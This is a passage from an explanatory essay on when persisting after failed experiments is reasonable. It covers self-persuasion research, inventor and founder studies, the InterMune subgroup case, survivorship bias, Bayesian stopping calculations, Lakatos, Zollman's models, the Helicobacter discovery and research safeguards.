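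Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the theory directly in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), with 688 people in two experiments. People first did a difficult mental task. Half then learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before those meetings, everyone privately estimated their own performance. Those who had been told about the money were significantly more overconfident than the rest, although they had no new information about their performance.

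Schwardmann and van der Weele also tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive. They gave people partly random feedback, so that some became more confident by luck, and these people were more persuasive in the meetings. The results support both parts of the theory, that expecting to persuade makes people more confident and that confidence helps them persuade. They can't show that the tendency evolved because it helps people persuade, since people could also learn from experience that confidence works.

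For *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and van der Weele questioned debaters at international tournaments, where organisers assign sides at random. Those who had to argue for a motion became more inclined than their opponents to believe factual claims that supported it, and each side was more confident in its own position. Because of the random assignment, the debaters' earlier opinions can't explain this. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, and also when accurate answers earned ten times as much money.

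Arguing for a position can make people less opposed to it, even without an opponent or an audience. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) discusses a large replication in which people wrote essays arguing against their own opinion. Afterwards they were less hostile to the position they had defended than people who had written about something neutral. According to the classic theory of cognitive dissonance, people change their attitudes to fit what they have freely done. The shift should therefore have been bigger in those who felt free to refuse, but freedom to refuse made no significant difference.

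### Pitching to funders

Researchers applying for grants and founders pitching to investors have to make the strongest case they can for an idea whose failures they know better than anyone. If they react as the debaters did, preparing that case will make them more confident without adding any evidence. A founder who rehearses the story of the twentieth sales page forty times will say very little about the other nineteen, and may end up more confident than when he started.

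Funders could add to the problem even if pitching didn't change founders' own beliefs. Suppose 100 founders have equally poor ideas, but by chance some are much more confident than others. If confidence helps persuade investors, funded founders will be more confident on average than unfunded ones. An investor who meets the funded founders later will find them sincere, but their sincerity isn't evidence that their ideas are good.

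None of these experiments tested the effect in people raising money for their own projects. The debaters argued for an assigned side of a public question and had no failed trials of their own to explain away. A founder chose his idea and may depend on it for a living, which could make the effect stronger, but he has exact figures, which could make it weaker if Sloman and colleagues are right about vagueness. The tournament study also didn't measure whether debaters later made worse decisions, and a founder's extra confidence does most harm if it leads him to borrow money or run another year of trials. There are field data on inventors who continued after experts advised them to stop, but nobody randomly assigned some of them to pitch.

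A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether preparing a pitch makes people believe it. A funder would set the dates of its pitch meetings at random and ask all the applicants in the same week how likely their project is to succeed. Applicants would answer in private and be rewarded for accuracy. If preparation does increase belief, those due to present the next day should give higher figures than those with a month to wait.

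## Inventors, founders and companies that keep going

A founder who has talked himself into believing in his product may still sell it. If customers keep paying, his poor reasons for believing in it hardly matter, because he wanted the money. But the capsule researcher wants a capsule that improves memory, and a significant result is only evidence that she has found one.

Suppose the founder makes twenty courses. Nineteen sell almost nothing, and the twentieth, on bookkeeping for plumbers, brings in £3,000 a month for three years. He should subtract what the other nineteen cost him, but he doesn't need to correct the £108,000 for the number of courses he tried, because the money is real even if he was lucky to find a course that sells. Trying many ideas until one earns lasting revenue is a sensible way to search for a payoff if he can afford the failures.

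He was testing a claim with the twenty versions of his sales page. Say he earns £50 per course. The lucky batch of 29 sales brought in £1,450 instead of the usual £1,000 from 20 sales, and he can keep the extra £450. But he gets into trouble if he forecasts 29 sales from every 1,000 visitors. Suppose each visitor costs him £1.20 in advertising. He would make £250 per 1,000 visitors with 29 sales, but lose £200 with 20. If he buys 50,000 visitors, he will expect to make £12,500 and will probably lose about £10,000.

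It does no harm to use the twentieth version. If all the versions are equally good, he loses nothing by choosing it, and if they differ, the one that sold most is the best bet. He just has to expect less from it. Suppose the versions' true sales vary with a standard deviation of 2 per 1,000 visitors. Luck gives each batch a standard deviation of about 4.4, so most of the nine extra sales are probably luck. The best estimate of the twentieth version's true sales per 1,000 visitors is

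20 + 9 × 2²/(2² + 4.4²) = 21.5,

which is too few to pay for the advertising.

Many new businesses have no sales yet, so their founders watch an indicator such as sign-ups to a mailing list. A founder who keeps changing one idea until sign-ups rise is repeating the capsule researcher's mistake. He can also be misled by a rise that isn't due to luck. If he offers a free calendar, sign-ups might double every time he tries it because people want the calendar, but they may never buy a course. Even revenue can be an indicator. He has earned the money from a good first month, but if he gives up his job because of it, he is predicting how later months will go.

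### Inventors who were told to stop

Someone outside a project can sometimes judge its chances better than the person running it. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor perseverance after being told to quit*, surveyed independent inventors who had received what the researchers call "highly diagnostic" advice to stop, meaning that the advice was a good guide to an invention's prospects. Of these inventors, 29 per cent still kept spending money and 51 per cent kept spending time, so at least 22 per cent kept spending time but not money.

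After the advice, optimists spent 166 per cent more than pessimists. Past spending also predicted persistence, and inventors who had already spent $10,000 went on to spend another $10,000. This fits the sunk-cost experiments, but nobody had randomly assigned the inventors' earlier spending. Some inventors could have spent more both before and after the advice because an engine costs more to develop than a bottle opener, or because they were richer.

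Inventors were also more overconfident than the general population, but overconfidence in their own judgement did not affect whether they persisted. Adomdza, in *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, a thesis on inventors who had sought advice from a Canadian agency, likewise found no significant effect of overconfidence. Optimism did have an effect, and so did the illusion of control, which is the belief that one can influence things that are really outside one's control. Inventors who had spent more time on their inventions were more likely to discount the advice. They may have been justifying the time they had spent, but someone who has worked on an invention for five years may also know things about it that an evaluator doesn't. (Adomdza worked on both studies, so they are not independent.)

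Advice to stop may even encourage some people to continue. Michaelis, Spivack and colleagues (2026) report in *I'll Prove You Wrong!* that many entrepreneurs become more determined when investors, friends or mentors doubt them. A founder who reacts this way to every doubter will do so even when the doubter has a good reason.

The figures on inventors show what they did after the advice, not how their inventions turned out. If the advice was as good as Åstebro and colleagues say, most of those who continued probably lost what they spent. The group as a whole could still have profited from continuing if one or two inventions made a fortune.

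### Training founders to test their ideas

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, tried to change how founders decide whether to keep going. They ran four randomised trials with 759 firms, mostly new ones. All founders attended the same number of classes and learned the same tools, including customer interviews, surveys and A/B tests. But only half learned to write down a theory of why their business should work, derive hypotheses from it, test them and revise their beliefs. Research assistants then phoned the founders about every four weeks, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London.

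One of the trained founders in London sold consumer electronics. He believed customers don't care about technical details and only want their problem solved, so he predicted he would sell more by advertising solutions instead of products. He advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices, and they sold much better than the others. Unlike the founder with the sales page, he had a theory and made a prediction that could have failed. But he compared different cards, and the ones he picked may already have been more popular.

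The table gives the estimated effect of the training in each trial, with p-values in brackets. A radical pivot is a major change to what a business offers or who it sells to.

| Trial | Firms | Projects ended (percentage points) | Radical pivots per firm | Revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 (0.65) | +0.26 (0.02) | +€10,799 (0.13) |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 (0.04) | +0.01 (0.86) | +€1,517 (0.14) |
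| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 (0.08) | −0.47 (0.19) | +€3,254 (0.03) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 (0.04) | −0.04 (0.59) | +€12,228 (0.16) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 (0.001) | −0.05 (0.49) | +€6,999 (0.03) |

The clearest result is that training made founders 9.8 percentage points more likely to end their projects. About 34 per cent of all the founders ended theirs. Camuffo and colleagues also report that trained founders stopped about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. That calculation includes all 759 firms, although two-thirds of them never stopped, so it partly reflects the higher share of trained founders who stopped.

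Camuffo and colleagues see the extra closures as a sign of better decisions, because founders save time and money by dropping ideas that won't work. But nobody knows how the abandoned projects would have done, and a course that merely discouraged people would also have increased closures. Suppose that 10 of 100 founders have ideas that would earn €1 million each, and the other 90 have ideas that would each lose a further €20,000. Suppose also that the training makes ten more of them stop, raising the closure rate by ten percentage points. If all ten have bad ideas, they save €200,000 in total. If the ten stop at random, they save, on average, €180,000 on nine bad ideas but give up €1 million on a good one.

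Trained firms earned an average of €6,999 more in revenue, which is the best evidence that the training did more than discourage people. But many firms earned nothing, while the most successful earned €1,489,026. With about 380 firms in each group, that one firm raised its group's average by about €3,900. If it was a trained firm, it accounts for more than half of the difference.

The p-value of 0.03 for revenue is also fragile. Revenue had a standard deviation of about €83,000, so by chance alone the difference between two groups of this size would have a standard deviation of about €6,000. A plain comparison of the groups would therefore give a p-value of about 0.25. Camuffo and colleagues adjusted for differences between instructors and trials, and clustered firms by instructor when estimating the uncertainty. This is standard, but it makes a large difference here. For closures, the plain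 comparison still gives a p-value below 0.01.

In a 2020 paper on the first trial, Camuffo and three colleagues reported that trained founders made more radical pivots. None of the three later trials repeated this result, and the four trials together show no clear difference in the average number of pivots. When Camuffo and colleagues compared how many firms in the pooled data pivoted once, twice or more often, they found that training made a single pivot 8.3 percentage points more likely and more than two pivots 3.7 points less likely. They interpret this as more "focused" pivoting, in which founders with a theory find a better idea sooner and don't keep changing direction.

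That may be true, but Camuffo and colleagues are explaining a pattern that emerged after the earlier result failed to replicate. Only about 6 per cent of firms pivoted more than twice, and a difference of 3.7 points amounts to about 14 firms. Their explanation could also fit other results. They propose that training makes founders search more efficiently, which should reduce closures, and doubt their ideas more, which should increase them. They conclude from the rise in closures that doubt had the stronger effect, but they could have concluded the same about efficient search if closures had fallen. They ask for a more direct test of these mechanisms. A fifth trial could state focused pivoting as its main prediction in advance, as their course teaches founders to do.

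### InterMune's favourable subgroup

In October 2000 the Californian drug company InterMune began a 330-patient trial of Actimmune, its brand of interferon gamma-1b, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. An Austrian study of 18 patients had suggested that the drug helped. Raghu, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *A placebo-controlled trial of interferon gamma-1b in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, report that InterMune's trial missed its main goal, because the drug did not significantly lengthen the time before patients died or their disease got worse. Ten per cent of the patients on the drug died, compared with 17 per cent on placebo (p = 0.08).

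Prosecutors say that Scott Harkonen, a physician and InterMune's chief executive, then told his staff to run more analyses to see whether the drug might work for some kinds of patient. They say patients with mild to moderate disease seemed to live longer on it (*United States of America v. W. Scott Harkonen*, pre-trial order, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2009). According to Stanford Law School's *U.S. v. Harkonen* (2013), these analyses were unblinded, so the analysts could know who had taken the drug. In the mild-to-moderate subgroup, 4.8 per cent of the patients on Actimmune had died, a death rate about 70 per cent lower than on placebo. The legal blog Schachtman Law, which is critical of the prosecution, gives the p-value as 0.004.

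In late August 2002, reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Harkonen that the data were not enough for approval and InterMune would have to run more tests. On 28 August the company issued a press release headlined "InterMune Announces Phase III Data Demonstrating Survival Benefit of Actimmune in IPF". The subheading gave the 70 per cent reduction in deaths.

The subgroup result was a reasonable lead. Deaths in the whole trial trended in the same direction, and Raghu and colleagues wrote that the trial was too small and short to rule out a worthwhile effect on survival. A p-value of 0.004 would remain significant after a correction for 12 comparisons. But the trial's plan did not specify this subgroup, so nobody can say how many other subgroups could have been reported instead.

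InterMune then tested the subgroup result on new patients, as the capsule researcher should do with her seventeenth variant. *Effect of interferon gamma-1b on survival in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (King, Albera and colleagues, 2009) describes the trial, which enrolled 826 people with mild to moderate disease. An independent committee checked the deaths at planned points, using O'Brien and Fleming's strict early cut-offs. At the second check, 15 per cent of the patients on the drug had died, compared with 13 per cent on placebo. The trial was to stop if the death rate on the drug was more than about 6 per cent higher than on placebo. It was 15 per cent higher, and the trial ended in March 2007. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drug's effect on the death rate ran from a 23 per cent reduction to a 71 per cent increase, which excludes the 70 per cent reduction in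 the press release.

Morrow, Hilleman and Malesker (2021), in *Management of patients with fibrosing interstitial lung diseases*, describe a similar sequence with bosentan, another drug for the same disease. A trial of 158 patients missed its goal, but the drug seemed to slow the disease in patients whose diagnosis was confirmed by biopsy (p = 0.009). A later trial of 811 such patients found no benefit. Other researchers were trying different drugs, and in 2014 the FDA approved two that work, nintedanib and pirfenidone. In each of two large trials, nintedanib cut the yearly loss of lung capacity by about half.

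According to the indictment, InterMune's yearly sales of Actimmune had meanwhile risen from $11 million in 2000 to $141 million in 2003, mostly for pulmonary fibrosis, a use the FDA had not approved. The US Department of Justice's *Former InterMune CEO Sentenced for False & Misleading Statements* puts the drug's cost at about $50,000 per patient per year. In 2006 the company agreed to pay nearly $37 million to settle criminal and civil claims about its marketing of the drug.

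In September 2009 a jury convicted Harkonen of wire fraud over the press release but acquitted him of a separate charge under the drug laws (Wasserstein, 2009, *InterMune CEO Convicted of Wire Fraud and Acquitted of FDC Act Charge*). The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, with six months of home confinement, and a $20,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2013, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Conviction and Sentence in InterMune Pharmaceutical Marketing Fraud Case* (2013). The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December. President Trump gave him a full pardon in January 2021. The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary Regarding Executive Grants of Clemency* (2021) describes the conviction as based on "a misleading caption in a press release".

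Prosecutors accused Harkonen of data dredging, another name for p-hacking, according to Error Statistics' *Bad statistics* (2012). He argued that the US Constitution protects scientific opinions. The district court answered that a press release about a company's product is commercial speech and that the Constitution does not protect fraud. Schachtman Law still objects to convicting anyone for how they interpret a clinical trial.

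Wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, so the jury must have rejected the claim that the press release was an honest mistake. But its verdict was about how Harkonen had presented the trial, and someone can sincerely believe that a drug works while knowing that a trial has not demonstrated it. InterMune needed a second trial to get approval, but it would hardly have paid for one with 826 patients if everyone there had thought the drug was useless.

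### Success stories and survivorship bias

Survivorship bias means drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted while overlooking those that disappeared. People who learn about business from success stories hear mostly from the founders who succeeded. King and colleagues, by contrast, counted every patient they enrolled, including those who died.

Suppose that 1,000 founders have each spent a year on a product that isn't selling, and each spends £30,000 to carry on for another year. Twenty succeed. In talks and articles, they truthfully say that they nearly gave up and are glad they didn't. Someone who collects these stories will find that all 20 successful founders persisted. The pattern would be the same if 500 had succeeded, or only two, because nobody succeeds with a product after abandoning it. The stories also leave out most of the £30 million that the founders together spent on the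 second year, which comes to £1.5 million for each success.

This resembles the file drawer problem, except that the successes can be real. The twenty founders do have profitable businesses, but their stories mislead people about how often persistence works.

Smart Bear's *Stubborn Visionaries & Pigheaded Fools*, an essay for founders, describes a founder who keeps trying with an advertising campaign that is obviously failing. In one version the campaign eventually works, and people call this "success through perseverance". In the other he wastes even more money. He faced the same choice and made the same decision in both versions.

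Jason Kester, who runs a small software company, thinks critics are too quick to dismiss success stories. He writes that nearly all his products failed and that he lives comfortably on the profits of one. He guesses that even an experienced founder has perhaps a 10 per cent chance of succeeding with each new business, and concludes that anyone who tries often enough will eventually succeed. At those odds, ten independent tries give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, and 22 give a 90 per cent chance.

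Kester is right about trying different products, if the founder can pay for the failures and the 10 per cent is correct. But founders who fail ten times and give up are less likely to write essays about their success rate, so the figure may be too high. His calculation also doesn't apply to a founder working on the twenty-second version of one product, because the first 21 failures are evidence that its chances were never as good as 10 per cent.

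Researchers can avoid survivorship bias by enrolling founders before anyone knows who will succeed, as Camuffo and colleagues did, and continuing to count those who stop. To find out whether persistence pays, they would also need to know what the founders who stopped later earned from other work. Even then, those who continued might have had better ideas or more savings, so the comparison could make persistence look more profitable than it is.

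## When it is reasonable to continue after failures

Success stories can't tell a researcher whether to persist, but she can calculate how much her own failures should lower her confidence. The simplest case is a single claim that she tests repeatedly with nothing changed. Let p be the prior probability that the claim is true, w the power of each trial and α the false-positive rate. If the claim is true, n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − w)^n. If it is false, they all fail with probability (1 − α)^n. The probability that the claim is true after n failures is therefore

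p(1 − w)^n / [p(1 − w)^n + (1 − p)(1 − α)^n].

Suppose she gives the claim a 30 per cent chance at the start, uses a cut-off of 0.05 and fails five times. If each trial had a power of 0.5, the posterior is

(0.3 × 0.5^5) / (0.3 × 0.5^5 + 0.7 × 0.95^5) = 0.017,

or about 2 per cent. If each trial had a power of only 0.1, it is about 25 per cent. A trial that weak fails nine times in ten when the claim is true and 19 times in 20 when it is false, so she is right to say that five such failures prove little.

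But a success in a weak trial proves little either. The likelihood ratio of a success is w/α, which is 10 for the stronger trial and 2 for the weaker one. If her sixth trial succeeds, the probabilities change as follows:

| Power of each trial | After five failures | Likelihood ratio of a success | After a success on the sixth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 10 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 2 | 40% |

In neither case should she think the claim is probably true. She can reach that conclusion only by mixing the two rows, excusing the failures because the trials were weak and then treating the success as if it came from a strong trial. She would then multiply the odds for 25 per cent by 10 and get 77 per cent.

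### One fault behind every failure

The formula assumes that each failure is independent evidence. If one fault in the equipment or method spoiled all the trials, the fifth failure adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

Suppose there is a one in five chance of such a fault, and that with the fault even a true claim would succeed only 5 per cent of the time, by luck. Without it, each trial has a power of 0.5. After five failures, the claim then has a probability of about 9 per cent instead of 2. More failures can never push it below

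(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 0.079,

or about 8 per cent, because a hundred failures with a broken instrument are no worse than ten.

This is the best argument for continuing after a long run of failures, but it supports looking for the fault more than running the same trial again. It also makes any success before she finds the fault weaker evidence. If the sixth trial succeeds with the same equipment, the likelihood ratio is about 2.3 instead of 10, and the probability of the claim ends up at 18 per cent.

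### Pursuing an idea and accepting it

A claim that is probably false can still be worth another trial. After five failures at a power of 0.5, the chance that the claim is true and that the next trial will detect it is 0.017 × 0.5, or 0.85 per cent. If a real discovery would be worth £2 million, the trial has an expected gain of £17,000. If it costs £10,000, she should run it, while believing that the claim is about 98 per cent likely to be false. If it fails, the expected gain from a seventh drops to £9,000 and she should stop. (This leaves out the cost of checking false alarms, which is small here.)

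The number of trials worth running grows slowly with the reward, because each failure cuts the odds nearly in half. If the discovery were worth £200 million, she should stop after 14 failures instead of six. With trials of power 0.1 and a reward of £2 million, the same rule would have her stop only after 39 failures, at a cost of £390,000. Even that calculation overstates the value of the weak trials, because she would have great trouble telling a real success from a lucky one. She would do better to spend the money on a stronger test.

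Philosophers distinguish between pursuing an idea (spending time and money to find out whether it is true) and accepting it (treating it as established). A large potential reward is a reason to pursue an idea, but it doesn't make the idea more probable. A founder who says "it probably won't work, but it would be huge if it did" has a reason to run a cheap test, but not to give his investors a sales forecast that assumes the idea works.

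In the 1950s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid, stress or a mixture of causes, and few took bacteria seriously. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer have argued that the bacterial hypothesis was still worth pursuing then, because researchers had the methods to answer each of the main objections to it. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) discusses this argument and also describes Edward Rosenow, who accepted a bacterial theory too soon. Early in the twentieth century, he claimed that streptococci from infected teeth, tonsils and sinuses caused ulcers, and he advised surgeons to remove the infected parts. Other researchers could not reproduce his results using his technique.

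### Does the new excuse predict anything new?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos defended scientists who keep a theory after one of its predictions fails. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he imagines astronomers whose radio telescope finds planets in positions that conflict with the best theory of gravity. They can blame that theory or the theory of how radio telescopes work, which is Duhem's point again. Lakatos adds that scientists often keep a theory despite failed predictions until they have a better one. Mercury's orbit conflicted with Newton's theory, but physicists rejected Newton's theory only when they had Einstein's.

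The capsule researcher can't use this second defence, because the theory that the capsule does nothing has been a good rival from the start. She can use the first, but so can anyone whose experiment fails, so Lakatos needed a way to tell a reasonable defence of a theory from an unreasonable one.

Imre Lakatos proposed judging the whole series of changes that scientists make to a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he called a research programme progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and at least some of these come true. It is degenerating if the changes predict nothing new, or if the new predictions keep failing. A prediction counts as new if earlier versions of the theory, rival theories and common knowledge gave no reason to expect it. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return, and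 it came back on schedule after his death. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, which predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. It happened in Russia, and Marxists came up with an explanation afterwards.

By this standard, some of the capsule researcher's changes were reasonable. "The dose was too low" predicts that a double dose will work, which nobody who thinks the capsule is useless would expect. She tested that prediction and it failed. By the end of the sixteenth trial she had made fifteen changes, and all fifteen new predictions had failed. She never tested some of her other excuses. If the students did badly because they were tired, rested students should do better, but she tested pensioners next instead of rested students.

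Then the seventeenth trial succeeded. Lakatos asked only that some new predictions come true. If a useless capsule has a one in twenty chance of passing each test by luck, testing it in 20 new ways gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. With predictions like these, his standard works badly unless somebody also counts the failures. It works well for Halley's prediction because a comet was very unlikely to appear at the stated time and place if the calculation was wrong.

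The standard is more useful for judging what she does next. If the capsule works only at a double dose, in the evening, for people over sixty, then it should help a new group of such people, and the benefit should disappear when they switch to taking it at breakfast. If she tests these predictions and they hold, there is some reason to believe the narrow claim. If they fail and she adds another condition, she is explaining away failures after the fact, as Lakatos accused the Marxists of doing.

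Lakatos did not say when a scientist must give up. He thought degenerating programmes sometimes recover, so the most a critic can say is that one looks weak now and has poor prospects. A stubborn researcher can always hope for a recovery. The calculation with costs and rewards does give a stopping point, but only if the researcher commits to a prior and a figure for the power of her trials.

### How stubborn people can help a group

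Even if a researcher is wrong to persist, her field may benefit. If everyone drops an idea after the same unlucky result, nobody will be left to discover that the result was misleading.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with computer simulations in which scientists choose between two methods. In one version, method A succeeds 49.9 per cent of the time and method B 50 per cent. In each round, every scientist picks the method she currently thinks is better, uses it 1,000 times, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. The difference between the methods is so small that if one scientist tries A 1,000 times and another tries B 1,000 times, A will come out ahead by chance nearly half the time.

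In the model, nobody tests a method that she thinks is worse. If a run of bad luck makes B look worse to everyone, they all switch to A and get no more evidence about B that could correct the mistake. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found that groups can be more reliable when their members know less about each other's results, although they take longer to agree. A misleading result then reaches only a few people, and the others keep testing B.

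Stubbornness can have the same effect. Zollman gave some simulated scientists very strong opinions at the start, as if they had already seen thousands of results. Groups of these scientists did best when everyone shared results with everyone else, because they kept testing both methods until they had enough evidence to persuade even the stubborn ones. When stubborn scientists saw few of each other's results, many groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds.

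Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor added confirmation bias to the model. Each scientist works out how probable a colleague's result seemed on her existing beliefs, and the less probable it seemed, the more likely she is to ignore it. If λ (lambda) is that probability and t measures her intolerance, then

chance that she accepts the result = λ^t.

When t is 0, she accepts every result. If she thought a result had a 5 per cent chance, she accepts it about 22 per cent of the time when t is 0.5 and 5 per cent of the time when t is 1. Groups with this bias settled on the better method more often than groups without it, for the same reason as in Zollman's simulations.

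They then tried a stronger bias, in which scientists always ignore results below some level of probability. Groups often split into two camps that could no longer influence each other, and when the bias was strong, fewer scientists ended up with true beliefs. *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning* (2026) revisits these results and describes a possible trade-off in which some bias helps a group learn but too much does harm.

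These models do little to justify the capsule researcher's persistence. Gabriel and O'Connor's scientists ignore only other people's results, whereas she excused 19 failures of her own. They also share all their results, including failures, so a stubborn scientist keeps supplying the evidence that may eventually prove her wrong. A scientist who hid her failures would mislead the group by persisting. Even when persistence benefits the group, the individual may spend her career on the worse method.

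The benefits also depend on the problem. When the two methods differ more, or when there are more scientists or more data, most groups find the better method anyway and bias mainly slows them down. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) shows that the advantage of limited communication does not hold under all settings of the model, and real scientists rarely know which settings describe their field. A funding body can also keep an unpopular idea under study by paying a few people to test it, who don't have to be biased in its favour.

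Zollman's historical example was the bacterial theory of ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. His staining method was unsuitable for the kind that live there, and on the usual account his study persuaded a generation of doctors to abandon the theory. Radomski and colleagues tested this account by searching 162 English-language articles on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a related term. Researchers had apparently abandoned the theory before Palmer published, so his study can't have been the main reason. Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a better example of too much communication ruining a good idea.

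### The bacteria that would not grow

Two Australians, the pathologist Robin Warren and the young doctor Barry Marshall, revived the theory and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. People tell their story because it ended well, so it doesn't show how often persistence succeeds. But we can ask what evidence they had at the time that the capsule researcher lacked.

Part of their story looks a lot like hers. In 1982 they were trying to grow a curved bacterium from the stomachs of 100 patients, after earlier attempts had failed. Nothing grew from the first 34. Then the laboratory accidentally left one patient's sample in the incubator for longer than usual, over the Easter holiday, and bacteria appeared.

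But they already had good evidence that the bacteria existed. Warren (2005), in *Helicobacter*, describes seeing them in June 1979 in a routine sample of stomach lining. His colleagues couldn't see them, so he used a silver stain that made them obvious, and then photographed them with an electron microscope. He later found them in about a third of the stomach samples he examined. The failure to grow them was therefore a reason to suspect the method.

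Marshall also distrusted the success. In *The 30th Anniversary of the Culture of Helicobacter pylori* (2012), he recalls asking why the bacteria had suddenly grown when every earlier attempt had failed. All 34 failures happened because technicians had been throwing the samples away after two days, which is long enough for most bacteria but too short for these.

This explanation led to a new prediction, that more samples would grow bacteria if the laboratory kept them longer. The laboratory started keeping samples for four days, and more of them grew bacteria. Marshall and Warren (1984), in *Unidentified Curved Bacilli in the Stomach of Patients with Gastritis*, report 11 successes from 96 samples. All 11 came after the first 34 patients. If the extra time had made no difference, the chance of this would be about 0.6 per cent.

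They could also check the successes by another method. Two stains both showed the bacteria in 32 of the 96 patients, and all 11 successful cultures came from those 32. If the growth had been contamination unrelated to what was in the patients' stomachs, the chance of all 11 coming from that group would be less than one in half a million. The capsule researcher had no such check, because her only evidence for the effect was the test score that might have been a fluke.

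Marshall and Warren designed the 1982 study to confirm a link they had seen in a pilot study between the bacteria and gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Different departments coded the results separately, and nobody saw a patient's complete results until the statistician had all the data. The bacteria were present in 38 of 40 patients with active inflammation and in 2 of 31 with none. They admitted that the blinding was imperfect, because Warren sometimes received other material from the same patients. But a second pathologist, who examined 40 samples without knowing the results, agreed with Warren about gastritis in 36 of them.

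The link with ulcers was unexpected. All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers, which form just beyond the stomach, had the bacteria, compared with 58 of the 100 patients overall. Marshall's *Helicobacter Connections* (2018), a set of slides, gives a p-value of 0.00044 for this link and lists seven other comparisons. Multiplying the p-value by eight to correct for the number of comparisons still leaves it below 0.004. In the study's long questionnaire, only burping was linked to the bacteria, with p = 0.03. A questionnaire that long could easily produce one such result by chance.

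*The Lancet* wanted to publish the 1984 paper but couldn't find reviewers who believed it. Warren says that Martin Skirrow, an expert on similar bacteria, had his laboratory repeat the work, got similar results and told the journal, which soon published the paper unchanged. Experts had also disbelieved Blondlot, so disbelief alone was weak evidence about whether the paper was right. Skirrow's results were better evidence, of a kind that Rosenow's critics had looked for and failed to find.

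None of this showed that the bacteria cause ulcers, which in 1984 was still an idea to pursue, and Marshall and Warren wrote that a study like theirs could not prove cause and effect. Marshall tried to infect pigs and failed, so he drank a culture of the bacteria himself. Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory (2005), in *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, report that a sample of his stomach lining was taken beforehand for comparison. After drinking the culture he began vomiting, and a second sample showed severe gastritis. He did not get an ulcer, and the experiment had only one subject.

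Better evidence came from *Prospective double-blind trial of duodenal ulcer relapse after eradication of Campylobacter pylori* (Marshall, Goodwin and colleagues, 1988), which treated 100 patients with ulcers and followed them for a year. Among patients whose ulcers had healed, ulcers came back in 84 per cent of those who still had the bacteria and 21 per cent of those who had cleared them. The researchers assigned the drugs at random but couldn't assign who would clear the bacteria, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Teams in Amsterdam, Houston and Vienna reported similar results between 1990 and 1993. Marshall dates general acceptance to a conference at the US National Institutes of Health in February 1994, nearly twelve years after the Easter culture.

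## Safeguards and how well they work

Marshall and Warren had checks that the capsule researcher lacked, including blind coding and replication by another laboratory. Most such safeguards require few resources, but each corrects one fault and does little about the others.

| Safeguard | Fault it corrects |
|---|---|
| A log of every trial | Forgetting failures or relabelling them "pilot work" |
| Preregistration | Choosing the hypothesis or analysis after seeing the data |
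| Exact replication before any further change | Crediting the new conditions with a lucky result |
| Data held back for a final test | Testing an idea on the data that suggested it |
| Blind analysis (making choices with the outcome hidden) | Searching unwelcome results harder for mistakes |
| Criteria for quitting, set in advance | Carrying on because of what the project has already cost |
| A test designed jointly with a critic | Finding an excuse after a failure |

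### After the seventeenth variant succeeds

The researcher should stop testing new variants and write down all 17 trials with their conditions and p-values. This will remind her that the capsule has only about an 8 per cent chance of working under the conditions that succeeded. She should then repeat those conditions exactly, on new people.

With 100 volunteers and a cut-off of 0.05, a successful replication would raise that chance only to 58 per cent. She would do better to recruit 200 and use a cut-off of 0.005, which requires a gain of about 1.8 words. If the capsule adds 2.5 words, this trial has a power of 83 per cent, so a success multiplies the odds by 0.83/0.005 = 166:

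8/92 × 166 = 14.4, or a probability of about 94 per cent.

A failure would lower the probability to about 1.5 per cent. If a gain of one word would satisfy her, she needs a bigger trial of about 310 people per group, even at a cut-off of 0.05.

Before recruiting anyone, she should register the conditions, the sample size, the test and the rules for excluding people, and mention the 17 earlier trials. She should also show the plan to the colleague who doubts her. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* recommends that supporters and opponents of a theory agree beforehand on the auxiliary assumptions, the design and the analysis. That makes it harder for either of them to explain away an unwelcome result. They might agree to have a laboratory measure how much of the herb is in the capsules and to count the capsules volunteers return. A third group could study the word list twice, to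 check that the test can detect better recall.

For the blind analysis, someone outside the project keeps the list of who took the capsule, and the researcher decides which scores to exclude while the group labels are scrambled. Calling the groups A and B would not be enough, because she could still see that A was ahead and choose exclusion rules that widened its lead. The CERN physicists could have done the same by deciding which batches were faulty before looking for the dip. Few researchers use blind analysis. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* covers 515 studies that related brain measures to psychological variables, none of which reported a blind analysis.

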